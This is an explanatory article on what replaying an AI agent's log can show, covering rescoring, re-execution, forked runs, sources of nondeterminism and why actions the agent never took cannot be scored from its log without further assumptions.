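# What replaying an agent's log can and cannot show about actions it never took

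## What does an agent's log record, and what does it mean to replay it?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions. It calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step, repeating this until it finishes the task or runs out of budget. Most agents keep a log. Developers read the log to find bugs, and auditors read it to check what the agent did and on whose authority. A team that wants to change an agent may also want to use last month's log to learn how the changed agent would have done, before releasing it to customers. People often call this replaying the log. But the log holds results only for the actions the agent took, and a changed agent would sometimes take others.

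The problem is older than language models. Statisticians call it off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one decision rule would perform, using data that a different rule produced. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) points to medicine, digital advertising and recommendation systems as areas where it matters most, because live experiments there can be costly or unethical. The problem is harder for agents in that a single run may contain dozens of decisions, but easier in that much of an agent's world is software, which engineers can sometimes copy mid-run and run again from that point.

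### Runs, outcomes and logs

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a protocol for diagnosing failed runs, writes a run as a sequence (a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ), where each a is an action and each o is the observation that followed it. At the end, a checker compares the final state of the environment with what the task required and returns an outcome of 0 or 1. Some graders give partial credit, so in general an outcome can be any number from 0 to 1.

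The outcome is a fact about the environment, whatever the agent claims in its last message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by telling the customer the booking went through, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Grading the closing message would mean grading the agent's account of its own work.

How much of a run the log records depends on how the logger was designed. According to *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a technical report on a recorder for agent runs, the parts of a run include prompts, model calls, tool calls, effects on files and networks, and sub-agents. A chat transcript records much less. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) considers an agent that seems to have sent the same payment instruction twice. The transcript contains two requests and two responses,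 but it usually does not show whether the payment service made two payments or made one that left two traces. Jarmak proposes a log of typed events, with separate entries for sending a request, receiving an answer and storing the result, each tied to a particular run and step. Suppose the agent requests a support ticket, the ticket service creates it, and the agent's process dies before storing the reply. A typed log at least shows where the record breaks off.

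A perfect log would still be a record of one path through the task.

### Decision points, policies and branches

A decision point is a moment in a run when the agent chooses one of the available actions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose. A policy may be random. The probability that policy π picks action a when the agent sees situation x is called the action's propensity, usually written π(a | x). If a policy always picks the same action in the same situation, its propensities are all 0 or 1.

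For an agent built on a language model, the policy includes the model, the prompt, the available tools, the surrounding program that passes messages back and forth, and any rule that forces a human review, because all of these help determine the next action. Adding a line to the prompt can therefore create a new policy, even if the model is unchanged. Anthropic likewise treats an evaluation of an agent as an evaluation of the model and the surrounding program together.

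The logging policy is the policy that was running when the log was recorded, and the target policy is the one we want to evaluate. Older papers often call these the "behavior policy" and the "evaluation policy". A policy's value is the average outcome it would produce over the situations it meets. Off-policy evaluation means estimating the target policy's value from the logging policy's data.

Douglas and colleagues study something close to the simplest possible case, a streaming service that chooses an item for the one prominent slot on its home page. The situation is a user at a certain time of day, the action is the item shown, and the outcome is 1 if the user plays it and 0 if not. Each row of the log holds one situation, one action and one outcome, and the action doesn't affect the next visitor's situation. Most agent runs are more complicated, because an early action changes what the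 agent sees later and a single outcome arrives at the end for the whole chain of actions.

A branch is one available action at a decision point, together with what would follow it. With three available actions at each of ten decision points, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences of actions, even if the environment responds to each action in only one way. The log of one run contains one of these sequences. At each decision point, it records the branch the agent took and, at best, a list of the other available actions.

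### A refund agent

In an invented example, a company's refund agent handles 1,000 requests and makes one decision per run. It either approves the claim, calculating and paying the refund without human review, or sends the claim to a human. Of the 800 small claims, the agent approves 720 and sends the other 80, chosen at random, to a human. It sends all 200 large claims to a human. Afterwards, the company marks each request 1 if the customer ended up with the right amount and 0 otherwise, and the log keeps only that mark.

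| Claim | Action | Requests | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Approve | 720 | 648 | 0.90 |
| Small | Send to a human | 80 | 76 | 0.95 |
| Large | Approve | 0 | none recorded | unknown |
| Large | Send to a human | 200 | 180 | 0.90 |
| All | | 1,000 | 904 | 0.904 |

The logging policy scores (648 + 76 + 180) / 1,000 = 0.904. For a small claim, its propensity to approve is 0.9 and its propensity to call in a human is 0.1. For a large claim, it always calls in a human, so the propensities are 0 and 1.

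To save money on human reviewers, someone at the company proposes a policy that approves every request, which we call the target policy. We can use the log's 720 approved small claims to estimate how this policy would score on similar small claims. The log has no approved large claims, so we can't estimate the policy's score on those from the other rows without a further assumption. *Learning What to Skip* (2026) finds the same gap in agent workflows, where a log of runs that executed every step lacks the reward for skipping one.

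The obvious suggestion is to replay the log under the new policy. Whether that helps depends on what the word means.

### Four operations under one name

Agent software uses "replay" to mean quite different things. In LangChain's *use time travel*, a documentation page for the agent framework LangGraph, it means returning to a saved checkpoint and rerunning all later steps, including model calls that may return something new. In the documentation of OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, it means carrying out the recorded actions again while ignoring the recorded messages and observations. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a gate that authorizes or blocks agents' actions. During replay, the gate re-evaluates a stored proposal and issues a verdict, but no action runs. NovaFabric alone has five replay modes.

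Most of these uses come down to one of four operations, or a mixture of them.

| Operation | Takes in | Gives out | Applied to the refund log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescoring | A stored run and a grader | A score for that run | 1,000 marks for the decisions already made |
| Re-judging | Stored decisions and a new rule | The new rule's verdict on each decision | A list of the 280 claims that the new policy would approve and the old one did not |
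| Re-execution | A starting state and the recorded actions | A rebuilt state, and observations to compare with the record | The same 720 payments, sent to a test copy of the payment system |
| Forked run | A saved or rebuilt intermediate state and one change | A new run with its own outcome | One large claim, approved this time, and the mark it earns |

**Rescoring**, which means grading a stored log again, takes the least computation of the kinds of replay. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, has a command for it. The institute's *Scoring Workflow* explains that the command reads a stored log and applies either the original scorer or a different one, without rerunning the agent's model. By default, it adds the new scores beside the old ones. If the grader is fixed code, rescoring should return the old score, which makes it a useful check on the record-keeping. If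 somebody changes the grader, the score can change even though the run hasn't. Anthropic reports a case where a different grader would be useful. Its model Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem from a public benchmark, found a loophole in the airline's rules that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the grader marked it as a failure.

A benchmark for agents that answer questions about building sensors shows how much the word can cover even in a paper that defines it with care. Kim and Lee (2026), in *BTS-AgentBench*, distinguish three replay operations:

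- *Selection replay* starts from the frozen sensor catalog and reruns the procedure that chose the benchmark's tasks. It should recover the same tasks in the same order.
- *Artifact replay* starts from the chosen tasks and recomputes their reference answers from the raw measurements. One task asks for the reading nearest to 07:03 on a certain morning, and the computation has to come back with the value 12.9457, recorded 23.64 seconds after the minute.
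- *Trajectory rescoring* applies the frozen grader to the stored messages, tool calls and outputs of an agent's run.

Only trajectory rescoring concerns what an evaluated agent did. Selection replay and artifact replay rebuild the benchmark, and Kim and Lee report that the rebuilt files matched the released ones byte for byte. This is strong evidence that the benchmark can be reproduced, but it does not show that a model would give the same answers twice. Kim and Lee state that artifact replay does not regenerate model outputs.

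Examining stored runs again can reveal failures that an earlier check missed. Kim and Lee kept 1,125 completed runs and examined 216 that had failed, including 123 whose final answer had passed its own check. When they went through the linked records of tool calls and intermediate steps, they found that 202 of the 216 contained failures the final-answer check had not caught. These findings all concern actions that the agents took.

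**Re-judging** replaces the old rule with a new one and does not use the grader. Fatmi's gate takes a proposed action, a set of rules and a snapshot of the system's state, and returns a verdict. In the worked trace, an agent proposes to send an email and the gate defers the request to a human. Replaying the stored proposal under the same rules and state gives the same verdict, while replaying it under tighter rules gives a denial. Neither replay sends an email. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a similar system for companies, makes this a routine test before a rule change. It runs stored cases through the candidate rules and produces a "decision diff", a list of the cases that the change would newly allow, send to review or deny. For the refund agent, the diff would list 280 claims, the 80 small ones and the 200 large ones that went to a human, but not the mark each would have received if approved.

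**Re-execution** runs the recorded actions again without having the model choose them again. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) says that the same starting snapshot and the same accepted events should lead to the same final state, even if the model produces different words along the way. A note on Martin Monperrus's website, *reproducible agent trajectory*, describes a test of this kind for coding agents. A short program reruns every shell command in the log and compares the output with the recorded output, byte for byte. A separate check applies the agent's file edits to the code as it was before the session and looks for the file states that somebody later committed.

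A re-execution is an exact replay when every action, observation and outcome matches the record. It can fail to match for reasons that are easy to miss. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restored identical snapshots, but the re-executions still diverged from the original run.

Replaying a log can also repeat its side effects. Carelessly re-executing the refund log, for example, would pay 720 customers a second time. To avoid this, NovaFabric's "mocked" mode gives the agent's program recorded answers when it calls a model or a tool. A call with no recorded answer goes through only if the operator has allowed calls of that kind, and by default any departure from the record ends the replay with an error.

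**A forked run** deliberately departs from the log. *ReplayRCA* combines forking with re-execution. To test a different action at step t, the software first re-executes the recorded actions before step t and checks that every observation is identical to the recorded one. Once the environment is back in its state just before step t, the software carries out the replacement action and adds the resulting observation to the agent's context. The same agent, with the same model and sampling settings, then continues on its own until it declares the task complete or runs out of steps, and the checker scores the new run.

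The agent's later choices are partly random, so the changed action may not be what caused a different outcome. *ReplayRCA* therefore also runs a placebo, in which it restores the state, repeats the agent's original action and lets the agent continue afresh. LangGraph's "replay" is nearly the same thing, a fork with nothing changed. Seyedkazemi Ardebili calls running an agent again "a new experiment, not a reproduction". The new run's results belong in the log as a separate branch. Jarmak insists that they must not overwrite the original events, because a record that mixed the two could look consistent while describing a run that never took place.

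## When does a replay reproduce a recorded run exactly?

To test a different action partway through a run, the software must first restore the run's state at that point. If the restored state is slightly different, that error may change how the new run ends, and comparing the two outcomes alone would not reveal it. The usual check is to try an exact replay before changing the action.

### Playing back and executing again

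A replay can match the record because the software played back stored responses, or because it ran the recorded commands again and got the same answers. Playback is easier to get right but tests less.

*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a recorder that saves the input and output at each "boundary", a point where an agent's program calls a model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. In a full replay, every boundary returns its stored output. On six recorded incidents, full replay made no model calls and reproduced each run identically in all 20 repetitions. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the stored outputs fix everything that could vary, and the models in these incidents were also simulated. Replay is faithful as long as each step's output depends only on its recorded input. It can fail if a step also reads something the recorder did not save, such as a clock or a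 database.

Full playback tests the ordinary code between boundaries but not the code inside them. In one of the incidents, a trading tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, in response to a request for about $1,000. The repair adds a cap inside the tool. If the replay returns the tool's recorded result, the tool never runs, and the bad sale appears whether or not the cap exists. Chawla and Koul made 192 small deliberate changes to the six repaired tools to test which kind of replay would detect them. Full playback detected none. Playing back the model's first response and running the tool live detected 51, including every change that would have let the recorded unsafe action through.

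*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) points out that playback also needs a rule for calls with no recorded answer. Chawla and Koul's software raises an error if the program crosses a stored boundary more or fewer times than in the record, but it would not detect the same calls made in a different order. Playback could reproduce all 1,000 of the refund agent's recorded decisions, but it could not supply the payment system's reply to a payment the agent never requested.

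### What has to be restored

Executing the commands again can produce a reply to a new request, but only if conditions are the same as in the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp divide the conditions at a given step into the environment's state, the state of the running process, and the history the agent sees. If the model or an outside service also runs again, it has to match the original too.

| What to restore | In the refund agent | How it can go wrong |
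|---|---|---|
| Environment state | Claims database and files | Someone has edited a customer's record since |
| Process state | Programs in memory, open files, position in the stream of random numbers | The snapshot contains the files and nothing else |
| History shown to the agent | Prompt, earlier messages, earlier tool results | The program shortens the history differently this time |
| Model | Version, sampling settings, serving software | The provider has changed the model under the same name |
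| Tool responses | The bank's reply to a payment request | The bank's system has moved on |

When resetting an agent's environment, it is easy to restore the files but forget the state of running programs. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a system for saving and restoring agents' working environments, the coding agents SWE-agent and OpenHands reset their files with Git, a version-control program. Git undoes edits to files but does not return a running program to its earlier state, so the program may no longer match the files.

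Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran into a similar problem with AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps. They copied saved database files back into place, but the software kept using the databases it already held in memory and gave no error. They found the mistake only because they had added a check that the restored state matched the saved one.

The random number generator is a less obvious part of the process state. It normally produces a fixed sequence of numbers from a starting value, the seed. To continue a run from the middle, a replay must restore both the seed and the generator's position in the sequence.

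### Identical snapshots that replayed differently

Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured the effect of leaving this position out of a snapshot, using AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark of tool-using tasks in which a chosen share of tool calls fails at random. They took 24 states from a third or two thirds of the way through six kinds of task. A fixed script containing the right answers then finished each task, trying each item up to 10 times. No language model was involved, so differences between continuations could not come from one.

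Every restored copy was byte-identical to its snapshot, judging by a hash (a short code computed from the saved data). The following results compare the continuations with the live run, using one seed per state.

| Continuation | States that differed, failure rate 0.05 | States that differed, failure rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh run from the start, same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by executing the recorded actions, same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
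| Snapshot restored into a process with the same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Snapshot restored together with the random stream's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The restored copies nevertheless agreed with one another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored five copies of each state into processes with the same seed, and all five gave the same continuation in all 24 states, at both failure rates.

For example, suppose the live run had used 30 random numbers by the time of the snapshot, so its next tool call would use the 31st. A new process with the same seed might begin at the 1st, and different calls would then fail than in the live run. Five copies started this way would agree with each other, but none would reproduce the live run. Rebuilding the state by executing the recorded actions avoids the problem, since those actions use up the first 30 numbers.

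The restored snapshots differed from the live run in 38% of states at the lower failure rate and 83% at the higher. This is close to what Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculated for continuations with independently drawn failures, about 45% and 84%.

The final grade, however, never differed in any condition. The script retried until a call succeeded, so a different pattern of failures changed the path but not the result. Comparing only outcomes would therefore have made the replay look perfect. A language model might respond to a failed call by giving up or trying another tool, which could change the grade too, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure this. They also wrote the snapshot code themselves, because the benchmark has none, so the rates of 9 and 20 in 24 are specific to their set-up. The same fault can occur whenever a program uses a random stream whose position nobody saved.

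### How often real runs can be rebuilt

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild a coding agent's runs on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real problems in public software projects. They wanted to restart the agent from intermediate steps, so they first needed to show that they could reach those steps.

For each run, Shen and colleagues started a fresh container, an isolated copy of the project's software environment, and executed the recorded commands in order, each with its original time limit. After every step they compared the output and a fingerprint of the state with those from the original run. The fingerprint combined the list of changed files, the command's return code and Git's record of the edits. They used 26 rules to mask values that change every time, such as timestamps, durations, temporary paths and memory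 addresses. They fixed these rules before the first agent run, so they could not loosen the test later to make a particular run pass. The comparison also allowed lines or characters to appear in a different order, as in a reshuffled directory listing. A match was therefore a little looser than byte-for-byte equality, and the fingerprint did not cover programs' memory.

Replay reproduced 70 of the 94 runs exactly, or 74%. The rate was 72% for a second, smaller model. Of the 24 failures, 22 differed in printed output, one in a return code and one in the list of changed files. The commands that failed to match were mostly Python scripts and test runs, along with some that wrote files or stashed Git changes. They printed values that change from run to run, such as random tokens or the contents of a data structure with no fixed order, and the masking rules could not recognize these by context.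 The median failure came at step 17.

Shen and colleagues dropped a run at the first mismatch, reasoning that a restart from a different state would measure a different history. This kept mismatched runs out of their results but changed which runs they studied. They could rebuild 90% of the runs that had hit the step limit but only 60% of one group of shorter runs. To limit the distortion, they drew replacements from the same group as each lost run, though this does not restore whatever was peculiar to runs that print random values.

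A strict test may also reject good reconstructions. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed 71 failed AppWorld runs and required the same printed output, database changes and grader verdict, twice over. With ordinary settings, 42 runs passed. When they reset the random-number generator to a fixed value before every step, 68 passed. Most of this 26-run gap came from text showing when a login token would expire. When they compared only the database changes and the verdict, the gap shrank to four. In those four, the rows stored in the simulated phone differed, although the output and the verdict matched.

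Ignoring the printed text from then on works when the software executes fixed commands, because the commands don't depend on what the screen shows. But a live agent reads the text, and Liu and Lu warn that it could react to the change.

### Running the model again

None of these re-executions called the model. Forking a run requires calling it, and so does showing that the same agent would make the same choices again.

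A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for each possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token, the same prompt often gives different text.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab asked an openly available Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York", and the other eight said "New York City".

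The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order of the additions. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations to keep the order the same for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the deterministic version took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach built into SGLang, a widely available program for serving models.

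*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the graphics processors can also change a model's responses significantly. Models that reason at length before answering are especially sensitive, because a small early difference can change the rest of the reasoning. In tests across several processors and batch sizes, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that the numerical variation is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and substantial between 0.2 and 0.8. Fixing the seed does not prevent this variation because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed fixes the random draws used to choose tokens, but the probabilities can still shift.

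Zhu (2026), in *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, shows that changing the order in which a model adds numbers can change the subject of its output. The model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sends each token through six of its many sub-networks and adds up their results, which can be done in 720 orders. Zhu changed only this order, at one layer, for a Chinese prompt meaning "a friend phoned yesterday". Under one rounding scheme, the 720 orders fell into 360 classes with different numerical results. The text that followed was about layoffs in 202 of these classes, hiring in 113, and something else in 45. Zhu did not measure how often real servers change the order, so these proportions do not estimate how often each outcome would occur in use. The experiment also showed that two runs can produce the same tokens for a while with different numbers stored inside the model, and diverge later.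 A matching transcript up to step t is therefore weak evidence that the model's internal state matches at step t.

Someone who runs their own model can control much of what determines whether a replay is exact. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, reports that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed replays exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran a small comparison between a server they controlled and a model hosted by another company. On their server, all 34 repeated model calls gave bit-for-bit identical results. On the hosted model, at temperature 1 and with a seed supplied, none of the four repeated calls did, but they could not rule out that the service had ignored the seed.

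A hosted model may also have changed since the run was recorded. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers can put a new version behind an old name without announcing it. OpenAI has offered a "system fingerprint" field to help customers notice such changes, but the hosted responses in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's test did not include one. If the original model is no longer available, even careful snapshots cannot reproduce its choices.

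### Exact matches and matching distributions

Many questions do not need an exact match, but questions about what would have happened in one particular run do. Suppose the refund agent mishandled one small claim, and someone says that sending it to a human would have prevented the error in that run, with the same tool failures and random draws. Testing this requires a replay that reproduces the run exactly when nothing has changed, since otherwise a new outcome might be due to chance.

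Now suppose the claim is that, from this point, human review leads to a correct refund more often than approval does. This claim compares two distributions of outcomes, so it requires many runs of each action, but the runs don't have to match step by step. Runs from the restored state with nothing changed must also succeed about as often as runs from the original state. Runs on a hosted model can support such a claim even if the model never gives the same answer twice, as long as it is still the same model.

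Some uses can tolerate an even less exact replay. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) replays recorded tool outputs to a live model to measure how much load agents put on a server. The similarity between the replayed and recorded call sequences was 0.92 to 0.94. That is probably close enough for planning capacity, but it would not establish who was responsible for a wrong payment.

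Whether runs count as the same depends on what one compares. Khatchadourian ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 invented data problems. The model repeated its final decision all three times on 84% of them, but repeated the sequence of tools on only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, all three runs decided to quarantine the record, but only one called the tool that alerts a human. That difference would matter to an auditor asking whether anyone was told. The rate of agreement also depends on the number of runs. If a system gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, three runs all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs of the same system all agree only 43% of the time.

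Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who draws conclusions from restored states should publish a replay certificate. This is the measured rate at which continuations from the restored state agree with a separate reference run, using a fixed rule for choosing actions. The researcher sets the acceptable rate beforehand. For a claim about a single path, agreement means an exact match when both runs use the same random draws. For a claim about averages, it means that a chosen measure, such as the success rate, differs by no more than a stated margin over repeated runs.

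A replay has to be checked against the live run or a state rebuilt by executing the recorded actions. The snapshot experiment showed that agreement among restored copies is not enough. A hash of the instructions for rebuilding a state is not enough either, because the same instructions can lead to different states if anything random happens along the way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give the example of an experiment by Min and colleagues, which rebuilt AppWorld states at 590 points and checked that the task, the step and the code were the same each time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no sign that the rebuilt states had differed, but nobody had measured whether they did.

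They also ask for evidence that the check can detect a fault. Their hash check caught all 45 deliberate single-field changes to a snapshot. By design, it could not detect that the snapshot had left information out, which is what went wrong with the random stream. None of the earlier methods they reviewed comes with such a certificate. Shah comes closest, proposing to report how often a replayed model call gives the same action, but publishes no figure.

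A certificate covers only the continuation that the researcher tested. A different action may depend on some part of the state that this continuation never used. Liu and Lu found two reconstructions of the same run that passed every check on output, database changes and verdict, yet gave different results for an action that was not in the record. The run had logged in 20 times. In one reconstruction each login produced a new access token, and in the other every login produced the same one. The checks missed this difference because only the first token appeared in the output. Liu and Lu then added a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first. Where the tokens were different, the first still worked and the program added a playlist. Where they were the same, logging out had cancelled the token, so the system refused.

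### What a perfect replay leaves out

If the refund company correctly restores the database, the process, the random stream and the model, it reproduces every run exactly. The replay again scores 904 correct out of 1,000, and the number of approved large claims is still zero. Another hundred replays would give the same results.

Letting the old agent choose again would not show what happens when a large claim is approved, either. The agent sends large claims to a human with probability 1, so even a replay that matched its behavior only in distribution would never approve one. Replaying the recorded branch can confirm what happened on that branch but cannot add an outcome for any other.

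## Why can an action that was never taken not be scored from the log?

Replay returns only what the log already holds. A short proof shows that no calculation on the refund log's 1,000 rows can establish how the company's agent would do if it approved large claims, unless somebody adds an assumption. This is true even though statisticians often estimate things that nobody observed, as when they use a poll of 1,000 voters to learn about millions of others.

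### Two worlds, one log

Two versions of the refund company could have the same customers, agent and human reviewers, and the same outcomes on small claims. In the first, the agent calculates large refunds correctly, so every large claim it approved would end with the right payment. In the second, the refund calculator has a fault that appears only on large amounts, so the agent would get the payment wrong on every large claim it approved.

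The agent sends every large claim to a human, so the fault never appears in the log. Both worlds produce the same log, with 904 correct refunds out of 1,000. But the policy that approves everything would score 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92 in the first world and 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72 in the second.

Any method that uses only the log receives the same input in both worlds, so it must give the same answer in both, or the same spread of answers if it uses random numbers. If it answers 0.92, it is off by 0.20 in the second world. The single answer with the smallest worst-case error is 0.82, which is off by 0.10 in both.

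Real logs vary by chance, but this doesn't rescue the method. The probability of any row is a product of three factors:

p(x) × π(a | x) × p(r | x, a)

The three factors are the probability of situation x, the logging policy's probability of choosing action a in that situation, and the probability of outcome r after that action. The two worlds differ only in the third factor, and only for approved large claims. The logging policy never approves large claims, so the second factor is 0 for those rows and the product is 0 in both worlds. Every possible log is therefore equally likely in both worlds.

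In *Exploration Scavenging*, Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008) call evaluation "hopeless" when the logging policy always takes one action and the target policy always takes another. They also prove that evaluation can fail even if the log contains many instances of every action. Their example has two equally common situations and two actions. The logging policy takes action 0 in situation 0 and action 1 in situation 1, and the target policy does the reverse.

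| Situation | Action in the log | Its outcome in both worlds | Other action's outcome, first world | Other action's outcome, second world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each action makes up half the log, yet the target policy is worth 0 in one world and 1 in the other. To help score an action in a given kind of situation, the log must contain cases where that action was taken in that kind of situation. The refund log contains 720 approvals, but none involves a large claim.

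*Learning What to Skip* applies the argument to agent workflows. In its main example, one agent plans, two write solutions, one verifies and one summarizes. A team that wants to save money might leave out the verifier once both solutions are in. The skip is safe on a given task if the shortened workflow would score at least as well as the full one. According to the paper's Proposition 1, logs of full runs cannot settle whether a skip is safe. That takes either a record of runs that skipped the step or a structural assumption linking the two outcomes. The proof again uses two worlds. In one, skipping never changes the outcome, and in the other it lowers the outcome on some tasks where the verifier was necessary. The logs of full runs are identical. (The proposition does require the full workflow to score above 0 on some tasks, because otherwise no skip could do worse.)

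The second world is plausible. On 100 programming tasks, the two solution-writing agents produced programs with the same structure 94 times. Skipping the verifier on those 94 tasks made two of them fail, even though the matching programs had made it look redundant. On those two tasks, both agents had written the same wrong code, and the verifier had been repairing it.

Sometimes the log contains the missing output but not its score. If this workflow skips the summarizer, it submits the verifier's answer unchanged, and the log of a full run already contains that answer. A grader could score it without a new run. This works only because the team knows exactly what the shortened workflow would submit. If the workflow skips the verifier instead, the summarizer receives different text and may write something that isn't in the log.

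### More logs from the same agent

In a log of n requests, the expected number of rows with action a in situation x is n × p(x) × π(a | x). For approved large claims that is 1,000 × 0.2 × 0 = 0, and a larger log doesn't help because the product is 0 for any n. If the agent had approved 1% of large claims at random, 1,000 requests would yield about two such rows and a million would yield about 2,000.

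It can be hard to tell from a log whether an agent would never take an action or would take it only rarely. An agent that approved large claims with probability 0.001 would still process 200 of them without an approval about 82% of the time. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) therefore measures how often an agent would choose each action at a step, instead of assuming that the alternatives were possible. After a failure, people naturally ask whether a better action would have led to success. If the agent always does the same thing at that step, no amount of observational data can answer that question. The paper calls this the binding constraint in practice.

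Training a model on the log to predict outcomes has the same problem, as *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) explains. Training reduces the model's error on the logged pairs of situation and action. Two models that make the same predictions for those pairs will have equal training errors, even if they disagree about every other pair.

Logs from a different policy can help. Suppose the company ran three versions of its agent over the past year and one of them approved large claims. Langford and colleagues show that data from a rotation of known policies can evaluate any new policy that always picks an action one of the old ones would have picked. This holds even if each old policy was deterministic. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (2010) develops an estimator for logs of this kind. Langford and colleagues' result requires,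 however, that the choice of version not depend on the incoming requests. If the company ran the version that approved large claims only in January, when most large claims were for returned Christmas presents, its results might not carry over to other large claims.

### Reweighting the rows that exist

We can use a log to evaluate a policy that nobody has run, where the log has support. The standard tool is inverse propensity weighting, which *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning* (Agarwal and Kakade, 2019) traces back at least to work by Horvitz and Thompson in 1952.

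Write π₀ for the logging policy, π for the target policy and μ(a, x) for the average outcome of action a in situation x. The target policy's value is

V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) μ(a, x)

The plain average of the log has the same form, but with π₀ where we want π. To correct this, we multiply each outcome by the weight w = π(a | x) / π₀(a | x). An action's contribution to the average then becomes

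π₀(a | x) × [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] × μ(a, x) = π(a | x) μ(a, x)

which is what the formula for V(π) requires. The estimate is the sum of all the weighted outcomes, divided by the number of rows.

Suppose the refund company considers sending every claim to a human. In the log, 80 small claims went to a human. The old agent did this with probability 0.1 and the new policy would do it with probability 1, so each of these claims gets a weight of 1 / 0.1 = 10, and the 80 stand in for all 800 small claims. The 200 large claims each get a weight of 1, and the approved claims get 0. The estimate is (76 × 10 + 180 × 1) / 1,000 = 0.94, compared with 0.904 for the policy the company was running. The estimate is rather noisy because changing one mark among the 80 would move it by 0.01.

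The method is right on average if three conditions hold. One is that the policy that produced the log must have had a nonzero chance of taking every action the target policy might take. Otherwise, the method divides by zero.

The log must also contain everything that influenced the agent's choice. In the refund example, the agent chose at random which small claims to send to a human. Suppose it had instead sent the 80 with confusing messages, and the log had not recorded the messages. The 720 approved claims would be the easy ones. If the agent would have handled only 40 of the 80 confusing claims correctly, approving every small claim would score (648 + 40) / 800 = 0.86, but the weighted estimate would still be 0.90. Statisticians call the absence of such hidden influences unconfoundedness. Douglas and colleagues' logging policy ensures it by drawing actions at random with probabilities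 that depend only on the recorded situation.

Finally, the estimate requires the correct propensities. If the log listed the propensity to approve a small claim as 0.8 instead of 0.9, the estimate for small claims would be 648 / 0.8 / 800 = 1.01, which is above the highest possible score. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) has the software store the probability of the chosen action in every row, along with the situation, action and outcome.

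For an agent built on a language model, the propensity can be hard to compute afterwards. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) computes the probability of a recorded response by feeding its tokens back to the model and adding up their log-probabilities. But an agent can reach the same tool call through many different chains of reasoning, and the call's propensity is its total probability across all of them. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) treats the logging policy as unknown and instead simulates runs of the target policy, which requires a learned model of the environment.

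Even when all three conditions hold, the estimate only describes what would have happened during the period of the log. Agarwal and Kakade point out that it may not predict future results if circumstances change. For instance, a company that approved every claim might start to attract fraudulent ones.

### Keeping only the rows that match

Another method uses no weights. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, call it replay, although it actually filters a log. They worked on Yahoo's front page, which featured one article from a pool of about 20. For ten days in November 2009, Yahoo showed randomly chosen articles to one group of visitors and logged about 40 million events.

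To evaluate a new policy, the software goes through the events in order and works out which article the policy would have shown in each. It keeps the event if the visitor saw that article and discards the event otherwise. The policy's estimated click rate is the share of kept events in which the visitor clicked.

With K articles and a uniformly random choice among them, each event has a 1/K chance of matching, whoever the visitor is. The kept events are therefore a fair sample of visitors, but replay discards about 95% of the data when K is 20. Li and colleagues compared the estimates for one policy with its click rate on live traffic over the same ten days, and the two were very close on each day. The live pages also followed some business rules that the log did not record, such as forcing an article onto the page for a while. The close match is more impressive because the theory assumes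 there are no such unrecorded influences.

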